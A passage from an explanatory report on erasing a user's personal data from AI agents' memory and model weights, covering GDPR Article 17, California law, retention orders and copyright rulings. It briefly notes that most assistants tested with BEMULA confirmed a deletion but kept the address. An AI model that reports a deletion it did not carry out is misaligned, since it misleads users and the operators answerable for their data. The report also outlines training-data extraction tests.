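Whether deletion works therefore depends on timing. Suppose Maria mentions her address in March and a training run that includes the chat starts in June. If she deletes the chat in May, the new model never trains on it and needs no unlearning. If she deletes it in July, the deletion can make the model's later contexts what they would have been without the address, but it doesn't change the weights already trained on the chat.

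A trained model won't necessarily output Maria's address. Both OpenAI and Anthropic try to remove personal information before training, and a model may not memorise something that appears once in a huge dataset. But if it does memorise her address, more people could be affected, because everyone who uses the model uses the same weights, while a memory entry is normally available only to Maria's own assistant.

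She also couldn't easily have the address removed from the training data if it came from a public web page. Anthropic doesn't link personal details in such material to specific people, so it has limited ability to find one person's data on request. It relies instead on techniques that make the model less likely to reproduce training data. These techniques are suppression rather than removal, in Bogen and colleagues' terms.

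### When an agent trains on its own notes

*Position* (2026) argues that an agent should regularly move experience from its long-term memory into its weights by training its core model on it. The aim is for the model to learn general skills rather than memorise individual episodes.

*Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) does something similar with the part of an agent that makes plans. It retrains this part on records of earlier tasks, then clears some of those records from memory to save space. *Cortex* (2026) trains a model so that it keeps the benefits of a particular context after that context is gone. The tasks include changing the facts that the model gives as answers. If the context came from Maria and the training succeeded at this task, deleting that context would no longer make the model forget the fact.

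*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent can delete after such training. The agent groups its records by skill and trains an adapter on them. For each skill, the system then compares the trained model without the records to the original model with them, on examples not used in training. If the trained model does well enough, the system removes that skill's records from the searchable memory.

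In one experiment, the agent had 600 records for answering questions that combine facts from several texts. Three of the five skills passed the check, so the researchers removed 331 records from memory. The agent's score fell only from 71.1 to 70.9. It fell to 67.6 when they removed 331 records at random instead, and to 66.8 when they removed nearly all the records without a check.

The small loss is good for efficiency but a problem for forgetting, because the system removes records once the adapter can replace them. If an operator deleted those 331 records in response to a request, the agent would behave almost as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that removing records from the searchable memory doesn't erase what is in the weights. The removed records also remain in an archive.

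The experiment measures skills, though, and doesn't test whether anyone could extract a particular record from the adapter. A record of how to break a question into parts might teach the adapter only a general habit. But the training makes the model more likely to repeat the actions in the records, so if one of those actions was to send a plumber to 14 Alder Street, the adapter could also learn the address.

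Developers have a strong incentive to train agents this way. On six benchmarks, the full ENGRAM system scored 3.1 to 8.4 points higher than an agent with the same kind of memory but fixed weights. On simulated household tasks, it also used 43 percent fewer input tokens. If the practice spreads, operators will be less able to assume that an agent's notes exist only as text.

An operator could still make removal manageable by keeping the original weights separate from what the agent learns later. In ENGRAM's main experiments, each training run starts from the unchanged base model and produces a new adapter. If a user asks for deletion, the operator can discard every adapter trained on the record, remove the record from the archive and any data kept for later training, and train a new adapter on the rest. This is retraining, but only of the adapter, and it works only if the operator knows which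 records each run used. If the record came from a conversation with Maria, the operator also has to check later records the agent wrote while using the old adapter, since these may be derived copies too.

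## What do privacy and copyright law require to be deleted?

An operator who can find every copy of Maria's address still has to know which copies the law requires it to delete. Exact unlearning compares a system with one that never received a message. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the duty to delete depends on whether the operator still holds information about an identifiable person and whether it has a valid reason to. The two tests often, but not always, lead to the same deletions.

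### Who can demand erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, lets people demand that a *controller* erase personal data about them without undue delay. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a household assistant is normally the company that runs it. The person needs one of six grounds:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it was collected for.
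- The person withdraws their consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to the use, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. (For direct marketing, an objection is enough.)
- The controller used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Maria would usually have a legal ground for deletion. If the assistant stores her address only to serve her better, the operator would find it hard to argue that it still needs the entry after she has asked the assistant to forget it. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a form for the request, so typing "please forget where I live" into the chat may well count. The operator normally has a month to respond. An assistant that confirms the deletion but keeps the address, as most of the systems tested with BEMULA did, could put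 its operator in breach of the GDPR.

The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, some archiving and research, and legal claims. Each applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary for that purpose.

The controller must also report the erasure to everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers who are using it. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

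If the assistant has emailed Maria's address to a plumber, the operator therefore has to tell the plumber about the erasure. This is another reason to keep a record of the email when restoring an agent by selective replay.

### From the entry to the backup

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The table applies this definition to the places where Maria's address might be. This is an interpretation of the general rules, and a regulator could disagree based on the facts of a case.

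| What the operator holds | Is it personal data? | What a valid request would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Yes | Delete it |
| Profile or other summary | Yes | Delete it, or rewrite it without the address |
| The rule about plumbers north of the river | Yes, since it concerns Maria and hints at where she lives | Delete or reword it |
| Embedding | Yes, if someone could realistically link it to her or reconstruct the text | Delete it with the entry |
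| Log | Yes, if it contains the address or identifies her | Delete the address, unless a specific purpose such as security still requires it |
| Backup | Yes | Delete it, or keep it out of use until the operator overwrites it |
| Model weights | Disputed | Depends on whether anyone could get the address out |

Data in an unreadable format can still be personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that software may make that information easy to extract. The EDPB was writing about AI models, but its reasoning applies at least as well to embeddings, given how much text Vec2Text recovered from them.

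Article 17 has no exemption for backups. Britain's regulator, which applies a similar law, accepts that a deleted record may remain in a backup until the normal cycle overwrites it, as long as the operator puts it beyond use in the meantime. The operator needs a list of past deletions so it can repeat them if it restores the backup. Destroying an entry's encryption key, as in Linera, avoids most of this work.

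In one respect, Article 17 of the GDPR covers more than exact unlearning of a single message. A request to erase Maria's address also covers the invoice she sent, and the operator needs a reason to keep that invoice.

In other respects the law requires less. It doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent would have written without the address and add the missing entries. Companies also have no right to erasure under the GDPR, which protects only natural persons. Harrow Foods would have to rely on its contract with the packaging supplier, or on trade secret law, to get the mention of its factory closure removed from the playbook.

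### Do weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models do not store personal data. By that reasoning, nobody can demand erasure from the weights.

Part of the authority's case concerns tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores only numbers that reflect which fragments tend to follow which in a given context. The EU's highest court had found personal data in items such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, all of which point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority argues that fragments and their statistical relations lack this link.

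This argument is too broad because it would also apply to a text file, which stores a name as a row of codes for letters, none of them about Mia Müller. The relevant test is whether someone can recover the information from the way the codes are arranged. The authority replies that training differs from encryption because no key restores the full training data. That is true, but Maria would have a complaint even if only one sentence about her could be recovered.

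The authority's other argument is stronger. Under the court's case law, identification counts only if someone could do it lawfully and without disproportionate effort. Extracting training data takes expertise, and checking that the output is real requires access to the training data. Extraction may also be a crime in Germany if the attacker must bypass technical protections. One research team's attack cost about $200, but the authority points out that this covered only 25 million queries, not the expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

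The effort extraction takes varies between models and over time, though, so it can't support a rule for all language models. Some people could also confirm an answer without the training data. For example, an acquaintance of Maria's who sees "14 Alder Street" in an answer may know at once that it is right.

The EDPB adopted its opinion five months later, after Ireland's regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The Board's answer was no. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and regulators have to decide case by case whether someone could get it out. A model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

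- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

The assessment has to cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and these change with technology and cost. A model may therefore pass while only a company's employees can use it, but fail once its weights are published. Some models can't pass at all, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

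The Board's approach fits the experiments better, since how much attackers recovered varied with the model and how it had learned the facts. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, has also moved away from Hamburg's description. When opening a consultation on AI models, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

This dispute hardly matters for agent memory. Even on Hamburg's view, people can demand erasure of their data from an AI system's inputs and outputs, and the operator must respect their rights when the system queries a database. So if Maria's address is kept in an agent's memory and out of the weights, regulators agree that Article 17 applies to it, and the operator can comply.

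### Can a filter or unlearning satisfy the law?

If a controller trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the EDPB considers that a regulator may order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model itself, or both. The order must be proportionate. The regulator can consider the risks to people, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether the controller could fix the problem by retraining.

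Regulators in the United States have ordered the deletion of trained models as well as stored data. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face embeddings it had derived from users' photos without their express consent, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

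The EDPB also mentions less drastic measures. A company could wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object or ask for deletion. In Maria's case, this is the time between her chat in March and the training run in June. A company could also let people report that a model has reproduced their data, and the prompt that caused it, and then assess which unlearning techniques would help. It could also use output filters, or techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training.

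The measures on this list are meant for companies that train on personal data without consent because they claim a *legitimate interest*. Such a company has to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, and extra safeguards can decide the outcome in its favor. The Board warns against confusing these safeguards with what the GDPR requires anyway, so an operator can't conclude from the list that a filter satisfies Article 17. The Board also wants the test of anonymity to consider direct access to the model, where an output filter offers no protection.

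A proposed change to the GDPR would explicitly allow suppression instead of removal for at least some data. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, which the European Commission presented in November 2025. The change covers sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in an AI system despite precautions. Under the draft text, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), a controller who finds such data in a training set or a model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead keep the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission had in mind memorised data that could be removed only by re-engineering the model.

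The provision is realistic given what current unlearning methods can do, but it would leave the information exposed if someone else obtained the weights. It also wouldn't cover Maria's address, since an address isn't normally sensitive data in this sense. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor asked for a clearer scope for this exception in their February 2026 opinion.

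The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal for a company just because somebody else could identify the person. That might have helped a company that stores other people's embeddings and can't decode them. But White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They also want safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training.

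Under the same position, companies could use legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data, and people would keep a right to object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this basis shaky and reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February. The two sides must then negotiate, so the current GDPR still applies.

### California's right to delete

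Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code gives residents the right to have larger businesses delete their personal information. It is narrower than Article 17 in that it covers only information the business collected from the person who asks. Maria could have her own message deleted, but not an address that the company found in a public directory.

The business has to delete the information from its records and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. It also has to notify companies to which it sold or passed on the information, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. There are exceptions for completing a transaction, security, fixing errors, free speech, some research, legal obligations and certain internal uses that the person would expect. The last exception is fairly open-ended, but it would be odd to rely on it to keep a memory the user has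 just asked the assistant to forget.

It is less clear whether the right covers the agent's own conclusions. A profile that repeats the address contains information collected from Maria. An entry that the agent inferred from her choice of school and bus stop is also personal information, but she never provided it.

California's regulations are more specific than the GDPR about how to delete. A business can erase the information permanently, or change it so that it no longer identifies anyone. The business may leave a copy in a backup until the backup is restored or next used for a commercial purpose.

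A 2024 California law, AB 1008, changed the state's definition of personal information from January 2025. Under the new definition, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems capable of outputting it. This rules out defences like Hamburg's general argument that model weights by their nature can't hold personal data.

The amendment doesn't explain how to delete anything from such a system. Since the definition depends on what the system can output, a company might argue that it no longer covers information blocked by a good enough filter. But a system that still gives the address in response to an unusual prompt is capable of outputting it, and many suppression methods have failed when tested with such prompts.

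### When the law requires keeping data

Other laws require companies to keep some of the data that people want deleted. A German business, for example, must keep invoices for eight years. If Maria's bill for her assistant includes her address, the operator can refuse to erase the bill.

A legal duty to keep an invoice doesn't justify keeping the address on it anywhere else. The exception to deletion covers only what that duty requires, so the operator can move the invoice to an accounting archive that the assistant can't search, but must still delete the memory entry. Logs can be harder to separate because an agent's logs may contain whole conversations, and the EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, subject to data protection law.

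A court can also stop deletion. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to examine ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their articles, and argued that users who had obtained such copies might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and chats that OpenAI would have deleted because of privacy law. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI kept no logs.

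OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but the district judge upheld it in June. In October the parties agreed to end the order, and the court approved. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for data from 26 September 2025 onwards, but it had to keep the data already saved under the order and continue preserving the logs of certain accounts the publishers had identified.

Suppose Maria had deleted a chat containing her address in June 2025. The chat would have disappeared from her account, and the assistant could have behaved as if it had never received it. But a copy would have remained in a separate store for the lawsuit. No technical method protects against this, because the operator was required to keep the data. An operator can only reduce how much it must keep by storing less to begin with, as the exempt business customers had arranged.

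Such an order can conflict with European users' right to erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. The article's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American court's order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to show that keeping each category of data was necessary for the case.

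### Lyrics in the weights

Copyright law protects how a work is expressed, not the facts in it, and gives the owner control over copies. Courts have given different answers on whether a model's weights can be a copy, a question similar to whether they contain personal data.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced recognisable versions of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training data but only reflect what they have learned from all of it, and that users are responsible for the outputs they request.

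The court sided largely with GEMA. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics, because the lyrics had been in the training data and were too long and complex for the models' output to match them by coincidence. The lyrics were spread over many numerical values, but the law covers copies in any form, including ones that people can perceive only with technical help. German law allows copying for text and data mining, and the court accepted that this could cover the preparation of training data. It held that the exception doesn't cover a model that retains the works, because that goes beyond analysing them.

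The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, provide information about it and pay damages. The judgment could still be appealed, and OpenAI disagreed with it.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, but dropped its claim about the training itself because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. On one of the remaining claims, the judge decided that the model, which people could download in Britain, wasn't an "infringing copy", because its weights don't store or reproduce the images it was trained on. She later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

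The two rulings differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show that the models reproduced particular songs, while the London court had no comparable finding that the weights contained particular photographs. The Munich court's reasoning applies only to works that a model has memorised well enough to reproduce, not to every work in its training set.

That makes copyright law easier than privacy law to satisfy with approximate unlearning. Suppose a model no longer recites a newspaper's articles but still answers questions about them, as happened in MUSE. Under privacy law, that would be a failure if the articles contained Maria's address. It might come close to satisfying the newspaper's copyright, since anyone is free to use the remaining facts. But if an attacker could recover the text with a little further training, a court that follows the Munich reasoning might still find a copy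 in the weights.

A requirement to delete copied data doesn't always extend to the models trained on it, either. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but the settlement didn't require it to destroy any models. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all models and training sets that incorporate its work. That lawsuit, in which OpenAI was ordered to keep its users' deleted chats, could in theory also end with an order to delete its models.

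### Withdrawing a work from a retrieval store

Removing a work is much simpler if it is in a database that the model searches, as in SILO. An operator can open the database and find the text, so there is no dispute about whether it contains a copy. If a publisher ends a licence, the operator deletes the file, the passages cut from it, their embeddings and any cached results.

The operator may also have to check summaries and agent notes made from the work. Copyright law is more lenient here than privacy law. The operator can normally keep a note that records only an article's facts, but may have to delete one that copies its sentences. A licence can require more than the law does, such as deleting everything derived from the publisher's texts.

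EU law lets copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining. If a publisher opts out after a model has been trained on its work, the operator can respect that by leaving the work out of the next training run, but this doesn't change a model that has already memorised the text. The operator can retrain that model, try to make it unlearn the text, or block the text from its outputs. Under the Munich court's reasoning, blocking would deal with the copies that users receive but not with the copy in the weights.

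Keeping the work in a store also doesn't guarantee that the model can't reproduce it. As Liu warned, the model may have learned the same text from quotations and pirated copies elsewhere in the training data.

### What would count as proof?

Under the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a person who asked for their address to be deleted doesn't have to prove that it is still there.

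For stored text, the operator could keep a record of the request, how it interpreted the request's scope, and which items it deleted and when. If the operator has a provenance graph, the record can also show how it found the summaries and embeddings. The record should also list which encryption keys the operator destroyed, when the last backup expires and which recipients the operator informed. An auditor could test the deletion by comparing the agent with a twin that never received Maria's message, as Saleh and colleagues did.

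The record shouldn't contain the address or a *hash* of it (a short code computed from the text), because anyone could compute the codes for all 10,000 homes in Maria's town and see which one matches. A random identifier for each deleted entry is safer.

Such a record proves what happened in the systems it covers. It can't rule out copies elsewhere, although an auditor with access to the storage can make hidden copies less likely.

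The best evidence that a model's weights weren't trained on deleted data is a reliable record of the training data. If Maria deleted her chat in May and training began in June, the operator can use the record to show that the chat wasn't in the dataset. The same kind of record can show that the operator left her data out when retraining from scratch, retraining a SISA shard or training a new adapter, as long as the auditor trusts that the operator used the listed data.

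If the operator has only adjusted the weights, it has to rely on tests. The EDPB expects documentation of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. The tests could include attempts to make the model recite training data, to reconstruct that data, and to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The EDPB notes that passing them is evidence only that the model resists those particular attacks. Tests of relearning and quantisation would be a useful addition.

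The Board requires the chance of getting personal data out of the model by reasonable means to be insignificant. This is less strict than Deeb and Roger's definition, under which the weights must carry no information at all about Maria. The company must also document why it thinks the chance is insignificant. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may find the company in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has ever extracted an address.
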